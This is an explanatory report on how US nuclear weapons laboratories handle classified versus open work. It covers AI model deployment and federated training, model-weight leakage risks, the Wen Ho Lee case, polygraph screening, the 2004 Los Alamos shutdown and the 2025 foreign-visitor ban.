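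Moving data up, from an unclassified network to a classified one, reveals nothing to people without clearances, so staff mainly have to check the files for malicious software. Moving data down is much harder because someone must establish that the files contain no secrets. A derivative classifier can read a ten-page paper, but a simulation may produce more numbers than anyone could read, and a file can contain old text or hidden data that its owner has forgotten. Scientists therefore do best to develop their methods on unclassified networks and move them to classified ones once the methods are ready.

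The same problem explains why a supercomputer usually moves between open and classified work only once. After classified work, secrets may remain in its memory and on its disks. To return it to open science, the laboratory would have to erase or replace the storage and convince security officials that nothing remained in any of its thousands of connected parts, which is a lot of work for a machine with only a few useful years left.

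Sandia built an exception two decades ago, the Red Storm supercomputer. *Red Storm Infrastructure* (Ballance, Noe and colleagues, 2005) describes a machine connected to both a classified and an unclassified network, with the processors that did the calculations between them. Sandia could use one expensive machine for both kinds of work, but had to duplicate most of the equipment around it. Each side had its own cluster for storing and displaying results, its own tape archive and its own server for preparing programs.

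Livermore has a simpler arrangement, with its largest supercomputer, El Capitan, for classified weapons simulation and a much smaller machine of the same design, Tuolumne, for unclassified research. A scientist can write and test a program on Tuolumne and then move it to El Capitan with few changes. Uncleared colleagues get much less computing power, but they are less likely to lose their machine if the weapons programme's needs change. Mission and Vision would give Los Alamos a similar pair. NVIDIA describes Vision as a place where more scientists can test methods and train models before "higher-consequence work".

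### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI gave itself a limited role in the nuclear work. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say how many researchers had clearances or whether they could stop a use they thought unsafe.

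Most of the company's staff can't see the work, because helping to train the model doesn't give an engineer a clearance or a need to know. A company can examine conversations on a public service for mistakes and misuse, but on a closed network at Los Alamos it has to rely on what the laboratories and its few cleared researchers can pass on. A cleared researcher who discovers a fault through a question about warheads can't repeat the question to uncleared colleagues. The researcher might be able to reproduce the fault with a harmless question, just as weapon physicists publish on an unclassified material in place of a secret one.

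OpenAI also had to protect the model's weights, its most valuable property, because anyone who copies them has the model. This explains the briefcases. The laboratory was letting the model work on some of its most sensitive data. The closed network helps protect both the weights and the data, since outsiders can't easily reach the weights and the model can't send what it reads back to OpenAI. The drawback is that newer models presumably also have to be delivered by hand, so the version on the classified network can easily fall behind the public one.

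### One model trained at three laboratories

Siva Rajamanickam, a researcher at Sandia, said that commercial language models often fall short on questions relevant to NNSA's mission because their developers never had the documents on the laboratories' work. The three laboratories therefore trained their own model. They announced a prototype called Chandler in December 2025, after about a year of work led by Sandia and funded by NNSA, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*.

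The obvious method would have been to put all the data in one place, but each laboratory holds data that it can't easily share, even with the other two. They used federated learning instead, a technique for training one model on data kept in several places. One round of training works as follows:

1. All three laboratories start with identical copies of the model.
2. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own data, which changes the weights slightly.
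3. The laboratories exchange the new weights, but not the data.
4. Software averages the three sets of weights into one and sends the result back for the next round.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.40, and training moves it to 0.42 at Sandia, 0.48 at Los Alamos and 0.45 at Livermore. A plain average gives 0.45, and all three laboratories start the next round with that value. The software does the same for every weight in the model. After many rounds, the model has learned from all three collections, although no laboratory has sent its documents to another.

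The managers of the laboratories' computing programmes first had to sign a memorandum setting out how they would handle the data and transfer the weights. Sandia did not say whether the prototype's data was classified, but classified training is clearly the aim. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that paid for the project, said the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified data.

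### Whether the weights are classified

The contents of documents can leak even if the documents themselves are kept in-house. Language models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them when someone asks the right question. Preventing this is still a research problem for Chandler, according to Sandia Lab News. A model trained on secret reports might therefore hold parts of them in its weights, where nobody can read them directly but a user of the model could recover them.

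Under the laboratories' ordinary rules, such weights should probably count as classified until a derivative classifier has reviewed them. But a classifier can't read weights like a paper. They could question the model thousands of times without finding a secret, and the next user might find one with a different question. Even a model that has memorised nothing word for word could combine several unclassified facts into a classified answer.

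Until someone has a reliable way to test a model's weights, it seems right to take the cautious approach and give them the same classification as the most sensitive data used to train them. A laboratory can't take back weights that it has released. Developers can reduce memorisation by adding random noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate, but it is hard to say how little memorisation would be safe. The rule is restrictive when a laboratory adds only a few classified reports to an enormous unclassified collection, because uncleared colleagues can't use the model even though hardly any of what it has learned is sensitive.

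Federated learning also makes it harder to enforce need to know among people who all hold clearances. A Sandia engineer who isn't allowed to read a particular Livermore report might learn its substance from the shared model. The laboratories could limit who uses the model or train separate versions for separate subjects, but either would reduce the benefit of pooling their knowledge.

This doesn't arise with o3 as long as staff only ask it questions, because using a model doesn't change its weights, even if the questions and answers are classified. If a laboratory retrained the model on classified reports, the new weights would raise the same difficulty as Chandler's, and OpenAI might not be able to have them back. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, a leaflet that asks for sustained investment, proposes going further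 and using the laboratory's weapons testing data to build models comparable to the leading companies' best.

### Frontier AI beside weapons research

Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned in the center's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that a thief looking for commercial model weights might also pick up information related to nuclear weapons if AI companies work in less protected parts of the labs' computing systems. The classified weapons systems are on closed networks, but much of the computing around them is not.

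Wentz's second worry is that the government might misinterpret an attempt to steal a company's software as spying on nuclear systems, and respond much more severely than it would to ordinary commercial theft. Wentz accepts that the prospect of such a response could also deter some attackers. A third danger is that intruders will avoid the laboratories and target partners with weaker defences, particularly if the government builds its proposed American Science Cloud for sharing scientific data. Hackers linked to China have already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to reach valuable data.

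The warning applies better to the unclassified side than to Venado. Someone who wanted to steal o3 would probably find the company's own systems easier to attack than a closed network inside a weapons laboratory. An attack could plausibly be misread, but Wentz gives no case in which this happened. The point about partners is the strongest, because every new organisation that holds the laboratories' data needs good security, which the laboratories don't fully control. Wentz recommends strictly checking who may join the science cloud and keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories.

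Los Alamos officials have spoken about some of these risks, though not in reply to Wentz. Nick Generous, a scientist there, told Nextgov/FCW in 2024 that safeguards could include leaving certain data out of a model and controlling what goes in and comes out. The laboratory also keeps its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes, away from any accessible network. When Vox visited in January 2026, Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, addressed the popular fear of an AI that takes over the weapons, rather than the risk of theft that Wentz wrote about. "They think we're building Skynet; that's not what's going on here at all," he said, referring to the computer in the *Terminator* films.

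Companies are becoming more involved in classified computing. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system, set up with Amazon Web Services, for information up to Secret Restricted Data. OpenAI had brought a finished model to a machine that Los Alamos runs, whereas Amazon helps provide the computing system itself. The security of weapon data may therefore depend more directly on a contractor whose main business is not nuclear weapons.

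## Los Alamos from 1999 to 2005: an espionage case, polygraphs and a shutdown

The classified network at Los Alamos is now not connected to any other network. The separation was weaker in the 1990s, when Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the laboratory, copied weapons files from secure computers onto portable tapes. The case against him began six years of new rules, lie-detector tests and stoppages at the weapons laboratories. Some of these measures affected people who had never handled classified information.

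### The Wen Ho Lee case

According to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003), US intelligence agencies had evidence in 1998 suggesting that China had stolen secrets from the weapons laboratories. Investigators came to suspect Lee, a US citizen born in Taiwan, and Los Alamos dismissed him in March 1999. In a letter published that September, Rep. Ellen Tauscher, who represented Livermore in Congress, cited a recent FBI announcement that the secrets might not have come from a laboratory employee (Office of Rep. Ellen Tauscher, 1999).

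The 59-count indictment of 10 December 1999 was about the tapes, and the government never charged Lee with giving secrets to anyone. Thirty-nine of the counts, under the Atomic Energy Act, carried a possible life sentence. A speaker in the House (Congressional Record, 2000) complained that Lee had been free for nine months after his dismissal, and that the government seemed to have done nothing in that time to stop him from fleeing or handing over the tapes. This apparent inaction is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' argument in court that December that releasing Lee on any conditions would endanger the nation.

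Judge James Parker believed them and refused bail. Lee was held in a county jail in Santa Fe, in solitary confinement except for one hour a week with his family. By August 2000 Parker had seen more of the evidence and ordered Lee's release, but the government appealed. It then agreed to a plea bargain shortly before it was due to give the judge a large volume of documents, and Parker found the timing perplexing. FBI director Louis Freeh said in *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case* that the judge had suggested mediation in June and that serious bargaining began before the August bail hearings, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

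On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count. He admitted using an unsecured computer in 1994 to put a defence file on a tape, and knowingly keeping the tape outside the secure area of X Division, the weapon design group. The government dropped the other 58 counts. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records a sentence of 278 days, which Lee had already served. He also agreed to answer questions under oath for ten days about what had happened to seven tapes.

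Parker then apologised to Lee for the "unfair manner" in which the government had held him, and said that its top decision makers had embarrassed the entire nation. But he also called the offence serious, thought a jury might have convicted Lee, and said that 278 days was not an unjust punishment. He objected to the harsh conditions of Lee's pretrial detention and to the officials who had persuaded him that they were necessary.

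*Statement of Attorney General Janet Reno* (2000) defended the agreement on the grounds that Lee would now tell the authorities what he had done with the tapes. This is a good reason to accept a plea, but it doesn't explain the months of solitary confinement. Lee had also argued that prosecutors had singled him out, and Parker had ordered the government to produce records, including an Energy Department report on racial profiling. The plea ended the case before any court ruled on that argument.

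Lee's plea concerned only classified files, but the case also affected open researchers, because colleagues with backgrounds similar to his came under suspicion. After his arrest, most security investigations at the weapons laboratories targeted Asian and Asian American scientists, according to the trade article *Scientists Leaving Ignition Facility*. These investigations and the fall in Asian American applications to Los Alamos that Wilson reported suggest that, because of the case, the laboratories lost people who would have done unclassified work as well as future weapons designers.

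### The Rudman report

President Clinton asked for an outside inquiry on 18 March 1999. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board gave the job to a four-member panel that included the physicist Sidney Drell and was led by the board's chairman, the former senator Warren Rudman. The panel worked for 90 days and delivered its report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, in June, according to the Arms Control Association.

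The panel found that the Energy Department had given security too little time, attention and money. Managers rarely held staff responsible for breaking the rules, whether by accident or on purpose. The panel put much of the blame on headquarters, where counterintelligence had been "grossly underfunded" in the late 1980s and relations with the FBI were strained.

AIP's *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999) recounts how the report and the Senate hearings that followed repeatedly considered whether one department could manage both a secret weapons programme and other science. Congress responded that autumn by creating the NNSA, a separate agency inside the department, to run the weapons programme and its three laboratories. Researchers doing open work at those laboratories stayed where they were but now worked under an agency whose main business was weapons, unlike their colleagues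 at the department's other science laboratories.

### Foreign visitors and missing hard drives

Congress's auditors had already spent a decade urging tighter control of foreign visits to the weapons laboratories, and the three directors had to explain at a 1998 hearing what they were doing about it. The defence act of October 1999 required a background review before a citizen of a country on the department's sensitive list could enter a national laboratory. It also temporarily suspended most such visits until officials certified that safeguards were in place.

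Of the 1999 measures, the review of visitors from listed countries affected open research most directly. Even a physicist who came to talk about plasma instabilities, and would never see a warhead design, needed a review. The host lost time too, and a laboratory that had to wait was a less attractive partner when others in the field could simply invite a speaker. The department reasoned that a visitor may learn things from conversation that no document reveals. This risk is real at a site where the same people do open and classified work, although it depends on the hosts at least as much as on the guest.

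In May 2000 staff at Los Alamos found that two computer hard drives containing nuclear secrets were missing. The loss became public in June, and the drives turned up that same month. According to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000), Rudman said the problem did not surprise his board, whose advice the department had done little to follow. Although the drives had nothing to do with unclassified work, their loss made it much harder for laboratory staff to argue that the new measures were excessive. That October Congress expanded the most unpopular of those measures, the polygraph programme.

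### Who had to take a polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. If the reactions to the important questions are stronger than those to control questions, the examiner treats this as a possible sign of deception. The department limited its questions to spying, sabotage, terrorism, leaks, unauthorised foreign contacts and deliberate damage to government information or defence systems.

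The Department of Energy began polygraph testing in March 1999 with federal employees in sensitive posts. Most people at the laboratories work for contractors, so this left out nearly all the scientists. In August the department proposed to include them. The number of people subject to testing then rose and fell several times. Most of the figures below come from Cumming, who wrote for the Congressional Research Service.

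| Date | Decision | People liable to testing |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | The department proposes to include contractor staff | About 3,000 |
| October 1999 | Congress makes testing compulsory and widens it | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson says a smaller programme would be enough | About 800 |
| October 2000 | Congress widens the programme again | About 20,000 |
| September 2003 | The deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, recommends a cut | About 4,500 |
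| October 2006 | The department ends general screening | Only people in particular situations |

People had to pass a polygraph test before they got access to the most sensitive programmes, and again every five years. Uncleared postdocs were therefore exempt, but a physicist who published most of their work still had to take the test if they also belonged to one of these programmes. As a result, some of the staff who connected open and classified research faced a test that colleagues doing only open research did not.

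Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico objected that the department's first proposal went beyond what Congress was then asking for. He told the Senate (Congressional Record, 1999) that he accepted polygraphs in investigations with existing evidence of wrongdoing, but not for screening people whom nobody suspected, a distinction that shaped most of the later argument.

### The hearing at Livermore

The Department of Energy (1999) scheduled eight hours of public hearings at Livermore on 14 September 1999, followed by sessions in Albuquerque, Los Alamos and Washington. Tauscher's letter, written two weeks later, reports that scientists at the hearings feared that a false positive (a failed test by an innocent person) could end a career as quickly as a guilty verdict. They also feared that a distrustful workplace would make it harder to recruit and keep good people. Many said they would rather retire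 early than face random testing.

Tauscher wanted Richardson to withdraw the plan, so she had reason to choose the strongest remarks, but the department's own summary of the comments is similar. According to the Department of Energy's *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999), 87 people spoke at the four hearings and the department received 105 written comments. People complained that polygraphs had no scientific basis, that the plan would damage morale and hiring, and that they now had to prove their loyalty. Several mentioned their military service or their years of work on the nuclear deterrent.

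Much of the opposition to the polygraph tests came from people at the centre of the weapons programme. More than 300 weapon designers at Los Alamos signed a petition against the tests, according to Government Executive's *DOE lie-detector tests for employees criticized* (1999). A group of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia reviewed the research and, in Sandia's *Polygraphs and Security* (1999), found no adequate scientific basis for assuming that the tests could tell subversives from everyone else. Alan Zelicoff, a senior scientist at Sandia, said in Government Executive's *Agencies, employees spar over lie detector tests* (2000) that staff felt like "widgets rather than highly trained scientists and engineers."

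The department's reply did little to make people feel heard. Congress had made testing compulsory on 5 October, the day after comments closed, and the department concluded that it could no longer legally accept general objections to polygraphs. It did add an exemption for some medical conditions. It also answered concerns about hiring by pointing out that the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency tested their recruits and still attracted excellent scientists. This is a fair point about recruitment but a weaker one about morale, because people who apply to the CIA expect a polygraph, whereas a designer who had spent 20 years at Los Alamos had taken the job without one.

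The rule did bar the department and its contractors from punishing anyone solely because of a polygraph result. Scientists were not reassured, presumably because a failed test would still start an investigation, which could keep someone away from classified work for a long time.

*Lee indictment ignites polygraph, security debate* (Verton, 1999) listed other measures that staff and outside security experts had suggested, including spot checks at the gates, better computer security and examination of financial records. Another idea was to give some people two offices, one for classified work and one for unclassified work. That would have been expensive and inconvenient, but it addressed the movement of files, which was what Lee had admitted to.

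### False alarms

The department asked the National Academy of Sciences in November 2000 to review the evidence. The resulting study, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), appeared in October 2002 and argued firmly against screening. It illustrates the reason with an example in which 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, take a fairly accurate polygraph test. The examiners can choose how strong a reaction counts as a failure, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

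| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To protect innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, investigators would have to clear about 200 innocent people for every spy they caught. With the second, most of the spies would pass the polygraph and keep their jobs. A better examiner can't escape this problem, because spies are so rare that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

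The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, cited 80 research projects that put accuracy between 80% and 98%. Even if the test correctly cleared 98% of the innocent people in the same example, about 200 of them would fail. The association also argued that a test that works in criminal investigations should work nearly as well in screening. The National Research Council called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak". It found only one study that directly measured accuracy in screening job applicants, and that study was flawed.

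It did accept that screening might have other benefits, since people who believe in the polygraph may confess to violations or decide not to commit them. But these benefits depend on belief in the test rather than its accuracy, and laboratory scientists were unusually unlikely to believe in it because many of them had read the research. A trained spy might also learn to control the reactions that the machine measures. Tauscher's letter had already mentioned that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed several tests while spying for Moscow, and that Lee had both passed and failed.

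### How the rule shrank

The department took four years to act on the study. In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham acknowledged the findings but proposed to keep the existing programme. He argued that a polygraph result only led to further investigation and never decided anyone's case. This addresses the worry about unfair dismissal but not the number of false alarms, each of which would still need an investigation. Comments on the proposal were mostly critical, and managers at the weapons laboratories also objected because they worried about morale and recruitment.

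That September, McSlarrow recommended keeping compulsory polygraph screening only for people with regular access to the most sensitive information. The department formally proposed a similar policy in January 2005. The final version, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), went further in limiting polygraphs. People in high-risk jobs would have their personnel files reviewed every five years, and most would never take a polygraph.

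The department kept the polygraph for five situations: a file review had raised concerns about foreign links, another agency required the test for access to its work, an employee was going on loan to an agency that asked for it, someone was randomly selected, or investigators were looking into a specific incident. Testing about a specific incident had the best scientific support. Random selection was harder to justify on accuracy, but the department relied on a remark in the study that unpredictable tests probably deter people better than scheduled ones.

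The scientists won most of the argument seven years after they first made it. In the meantime, Los Alamos went through a much larger disruption.

### The 2004 shutdown

Los Alamos suspended some operations in December 2003, when it couldn't account for ten disks. NNSA said it was disturbed that staff "still have not learned to manage their classified media properly", according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. On 7 July 2004, staff reported two more classified disks missing. A week later a laser partly blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. The laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work with classified disks and drives on 15 July and nearly all other work the next day.

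The fullest account of the shutdown is *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and grouped them by three levels of risk. Each activity had to pass a review before it could restart.

| Risk | Activities | Examples | When almost all had resumed |
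|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | Mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks | February 2005 |

A few urgent activities continued throughout the shutdown under special supervision. The last of these returned to normal in May 2005, when the shutdown officially ended. It had lasted from one to ten months, depending on a person's work. Before even low-risk work could restart, every employee had to meet individually with a supervisor, commit to the rules, and complete reading and training.

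The shutdown also stopped unclassified research, although those projects held no classified disks. GAO judged that it only minimally affected research in fields such as chemistry, energy and the environment. Some scientists used the time to write papers. The National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, a user facility with very strong magnets, was affected most. Los Alamos flew several visiting groups home, some from foreign universities, and users lost at least 135 magnet days, counting each magnet separately. Work on a new magnet also fell about two months behind schedule.

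"Minimally affected" may slightly understate the harm to this research. GAO measured the damage largely by missed deadlines, and it noted that individual scientists ran much of this research without critical deadlines. A visiting student who lost a week on a magnet might have to wait a long time for another, and that delay would not appear in a programme's schedule. Still, weapons work clearly suffered more. Los Alamos completed the final design review for a refurbished warhead three months late, and repairs to a machine that X-rays mock weapons fell six months behind. Sandia couldn't build 300 neutron generators, a weapon component, because Los Alamos couldn't supply the parts.

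### What it cost

Los Alamos put the cost of the shutdown at $121 million and NNSA at up to $370 million, mainly because they counted different things. In GAO's example, a unit spends $10,000 a day on labour, 40% of it on low-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumed, Los Alamos would count only the remaining $6,000 a day, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the unit's last activity restarted. NNSA also added much more for administration.

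GAO accepted neither figure. The laboratory had not recorded how people spent their time, and when NNSA later asked it to reconstruct the records, Los Alamos said this would take 16,000 hours and $1.6 million. The true cost probably lies between the two estimates, since one was incomplete and NNSA admitted that the other was too high. On 23 July the Energy Department told all its facilities to stop using classified disks and drives until they had counted them, and the sites other than Los Alamos reported spending $13.2 million as a result, including $4.7 million at Livermore and $2.6 million at Sandia.

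The government paid almost all of the shutdown's costs. It questioned $14.3 million of them and cut the University of California's management fee by $5.8 million as a penalty, according to AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks behind Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005). The manager of NNSA's office at Los Alamos nevertheless called the length of the shutdown reasonable.

### Disks that never existed

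Reports that the two disks had never existed began to circulate in mid-August 2004, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The Energy Department confirmed this the following January. Someone had recorded bar codes for two disks that were never made, and a separate FBI investigation reached the same conclusion, according to AP's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). AP's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reported that the laboratory later told Congress it might have solved the mystery quickly if two employees had not falsified an inventory sheet to show the disks were there.

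The shutdown was at least partly justified, although no secret had escaped and the search of some 2,000 safes was for nothing. The false inventory was serious in itself, because a laboratory that doesn't know which disks it has made can't tell whether any are missing. Reviewers also found more than 3,400 safety and security problems, and judged that over 400 needed fixing before work restarted. The student had in fact been injured, in the kind of experiment that an open laboratory might run.

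The case for stopping hazardous experiments, classified or not, was therefore much stronger than the case for stopping unclassified computing and office work for up to a month. Nanos had already halted work with classified disks on 15 July, and he could have extended the halt to work with dangerous equipment and let everything else continue. He presumably stopped everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong, because he wanted to shock the whole laboratory.

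Los Alamos did make one lasting improvement. Before the inventory of late 2003, staff held more than 80,000 classified disks and drives. By March 2005 the laboratory had cut the number to 20,000 and moved those to 20 central libraries, where security specialists counted them every day. Scientists no longer had to keep track of disks in office safes.

### "Cowboy culture"

During the shutdown, some staff drove around with a bumper sticker reading "Striving for a Work-free Safe Zone". Managers and members of Congress were furious. They saw it as further proof of a "cowboy culture" in which scientists treated the rules as a joke, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Lab's 'Cowboy Culture'* (2004). Nanos accused many employees of "suicidal denial" about the threat to the laboratory's survival and said he would dismiss anyone who broke the rules. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico,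 the laboratory's most powerful supporter, wrote that it now had a reputation for being dysfunctional and untouchable.

The officials had a good deal of evidence. Los Alamos had mislaid hard drives in 2000 and disks in 2003, and a former FBI agent who had worked on the Lee case said that some scientists had disregarded security precautions. Reportable incidents of all kinds rose from 81 in fiscal 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004. A 2001 report to the laboratory's management had found that employees saw excessive safety and security requirements as an obstacle to their science. Even after the shutdown began, several workers took off protective equipment in a contaminated area, and another waited seven weeks to report inhaling acid fumes that had put him in hospital.

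These facts are stronger evidence of carelessness about safety than about secrets. The 98 incidents included a discharge of raw sewage. Most of the serious accidents GAO lists were burns, falls, shocks and exposures to chemicals or radiation, and they injured technicians and subcontractors as well as scientists. Those who blamed a "cowboy culture" attributed both the safety problems and the missing disks to one type of person.

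Some employees blamed the managers. They said retribution was common and the laboratory's leaders worried about minor security problems. Several told the newspaper they had suffered for exposing faults. Glenn Walp, a former state police chief hired to run security, lost his job after uncovering financial fraud and later received a $930,000 settlement. Chuck Montano said managers took away his duties after his audit found that up to 35% of employees were breaking purchasing rules. If people expected to be punished for reporting problems, that might help explain why somebody falsified an inventory instead of admitting that two disks couldn't be found.

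The scientists made three broader arguments, which were not equally strong. The first was that officials made rules without them. The polygraph rules support this well, since the department asked for comments and then decided that most of them no longer mattered. The second was that Asian American colleagues had come under suspicion because of their ancestry. The Lee case gave strong grounds for believing this, and the fall in applications shows that the belief had consequences. However, no court decided whether prosecutors had singled Lee out.

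The third was that tighter security drove talent away. Paul Jennings, a Caltech professor who had just finished a study of Los Alamos and Livermore for the National Academy of Sciences, warned that good people would go elsewhere if the laboratories emphasised only security. Many scientists said much the same in 1999, but these were predictions. The department could cite a commission that had described recruitment problems before the department proposed polygraphs, and Houghton, a Livermore official, blamed the budget, not security fears, for departures from the laboratory's fusion project in 2000. Security probably made recruitment harder, most clearly among Asian Americans, but nobody has separated its effect from those of pay, funding and competition from the technology industry.

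### The Hamre commission

Two years before the shutdown, a commission had tried to explain why scientists and security officials kept clashing. John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, led the commission, whose 19 members included William Webster, a former CIA director, and Burton Richter, a Nobel-winning physicist. It examined all the department's laboratories, including those that do mostly open research, and reported to Abraham in May 2002, according to Hamre's article *Science and Security at Risk* in Issues in Science and Technology.

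The commission thought the department's policies were putting both security and science at risk. The American Physical Society summarised five problems, the first of which was mismanagement. Headquarters, field offices, laboratories and contractors formed so many layers that no one was clearly accountable. Government Executive's *Dysfunctional management at Energy undermines missions, says report* (2002) reported that the security and science communities had "deeply held differences" over what needed protection, how much it needed and how to provide it. UPI (2002) reported that emphasis on security over science was endangering creativity, and that the measures of the late 1990s had affected unclassified laboratories as well as classified ones.

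This diagnosis is more useful than "cowboy culture" because it explains how both sides could behave reasonably and still quarrel. A security officer who is blamed for every leak but gets no credit for discoveries will ask for more protection everywhere, while a scientist who is credited for discoveries but not blamed for leaks will see each new rule as a hindrance. The commission's main remedy, in *Science and Security in the 21st Century* (2002), was to make the managers who run the research responsible for security, as for safety, with a clear chain of command from the energy secretary to the laboratory directors. It also wanted fewer layers of management and budgets planned several years ahead.

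The department said it had begun to implement 39 of the 45 recommendations, including some on integrating science and security, according to AIP. It could have begun without doing very much, and the events of 2004 suggest that much remained undone at Los Alamos. The restart after the shutdown followed the commission's principle in one respect, since research managers, not a separate security office, had to meet their staff and approve low-risk work. But they were carrying out an emergency order, not weighing security against science in their ordinary decisions.

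The department decided in 2003, before the two disks went missing, to let other organisations compete for the Los Alamos contract. According to GAO, the University of California ran the laboratory alone from the 1940s until June 2006, when a consortium that included the university and Bechtel took over.

A later National Research Council committee found that safety and security at the three laboratories had improved enough that they no longer needed special attention. Relations with headquarters had not recovered as much. Staff and managers felt that NNSA was micromanaging them. According to Lab Manager, the committee described a case in which NNSA officials had tried to overrule a laboratory's best scientific judgment on how to carry out a technical task. The committee recommended giving the laboratories' leaders less paperwork and more freedom to set the direction of research.

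## The 2025 ban on citizens of four countries

The 1999 law still requires a background review of visitors from sensitive countries, and in December 2024 Congress added a ban to it. Since 15 April 2025, the Energy Department has needed a waiver to admit citizens or agents of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea to non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia. The ban applies even if their work is unclassified and meant for publication.

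### What the law covers

Congress put the ban in the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Both chambers had drafted versions for the weapons laboratories. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that Senator Marco Rubio proposed a wider ban for all 17 of the Energy Department's national laboratories, but Congress left it out of the final act. In December 2025, the fiscal 2026 act moved the ban to a different part of the federal code and changed only its formatting.

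The ban, as currently written in *10 U.S.C. § 6222*, covers only facilities, or parts of them, that directly support NNSA's mission. Areas open to the public remain open to everyone, and the department may still admit anyone to a building that has no direct part in that mission and receives no direct funding for it. The ban also applies at nuclear weapons production plants and at sites that support the Navy's nuclear propulsion.

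In a statement explaining the act, lawmakers wrote that the department could divide facilities used for both weapons work and basic research, such as the National Ignition Facility. Dividing that facility would be hard because all its users share one laser.

The department may still admit these people to NNSA's facilities:

- US citizens and lawful permanent residents (green-card holders)
- people involved in inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency
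- people taking part in exchanges on nonproliferation, counterproliferation or counterterrorism under a treaty or other binding agreement

The ban depends on current citizenship, not birthplace. It applies to a dual citizen of Russia and Canada, but not to someone born in Russia who is now a citizen only of Canada, unless that person is an agent of one of the four countries. The law does not define "agent".

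The energy secretary, acting through the head of NNSA, can waive the ban for an individual. At least 30 days before admitting the person, the secretary must certify to Congress that:

1. Admitting the person is in the national security interests of the United States.
2. Nobody will reveal classified or restricted data to the person as a result.
3. The department has consulted other relevant agencies about reducing the risks.
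4. The background review found no previously unreported ties to military or intelligence organisations associated with the four countries.

The Department of Energy has to finish the background review before it can certify the result. Congress has said that reviews should take no more than 15 days, but the department advises laboratories to allow at least 45. On that schedule a waiver takes about two and a half months, plus the time needed to persuade a cabinet secretary to sign. The national security condition may be harder to meet than the deadline. It is difficult to argue that a physicist's visit to study a new magnetic material serves national security, even if the physicist is harmless.

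### Access withdrawn at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos Neutron Science Center (LANSCE) is a user facility where an accelerator produces neutrons for experiments. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Communication to the LANSCE User Community* said that the laboratory would withdraw physical and computer access from citizens of the four countries who held approvals running past 14 April 2025. The laboratory did not suggest that these people had done anything wrong.

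LANSCE still accepts proposals from teams that include citizens of the four countries, as long as the team has other members. The excluded members can't come to the site or log in to its systems. They can presumably help design the experiment and write the paper, because the department's rules on access to information exempt results that a team has documented it will publish, if the subject isn't sensitive. But they can't adjust the experiment while it is running, and students among them can't learn to use the instrument.

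The law concerns admission to physical areas and doesn't mention computers, so Los Alamos seems to have read it broadly. This is reasonable because a ban on visits would achieve little if the same person could control an instrument from abroad. But the broad reading also rules out remote access, the most obvious alternative for a scientist who can't visit.

In early 2025 Rep. Pat Harrigan of North Carolina asked laboratory directors how many Chinese citizens worked at or visited their laboratories. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, replied that about 100 people there were citizens of the four countries and that the number was falling ahead of the deadline, AIP reported. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, said Livermore was also coming into compliance. A hundred people is equivalent to about 0.6% of the Los Alamos staff. That figure only roughly indicates how many lost access, since some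 may have had green cards and others may have been about to leave.

Livermore and Sandia do not seem to have published comparable figures, and there is no public list of affected projects or count of waivers. The department must know the number of waivers because it has to certify each one to Congress. It could publish an annual total without revealing anything about the individuals.

The ban also affects hiring. In a job advertisement on the website Monster, Los Alamos warns applicants about the ban and specifies that it includes citizens of Hong Kong and Macau who don't have green cards. The advertisement treats the whole laboratory as a facility that supports NNSA's mission, which suggests that Los Alamos has not tried to separate buildings used only for open research. The Energy Department's order of March 2026 likewise applies the ban to "any facility" of the three laboratories except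 areas open to the public. The department can be stricter than Congress because the law allows it to admit people to unrelated buildings but doesn't require it to.

This strict reading limits what the Livermore Valley Open Campus can do for foreign partners. A visiting Chinese engineer may attend a public event there but can't work in a laboratory closed to the public.

### From subject matter to citizenship

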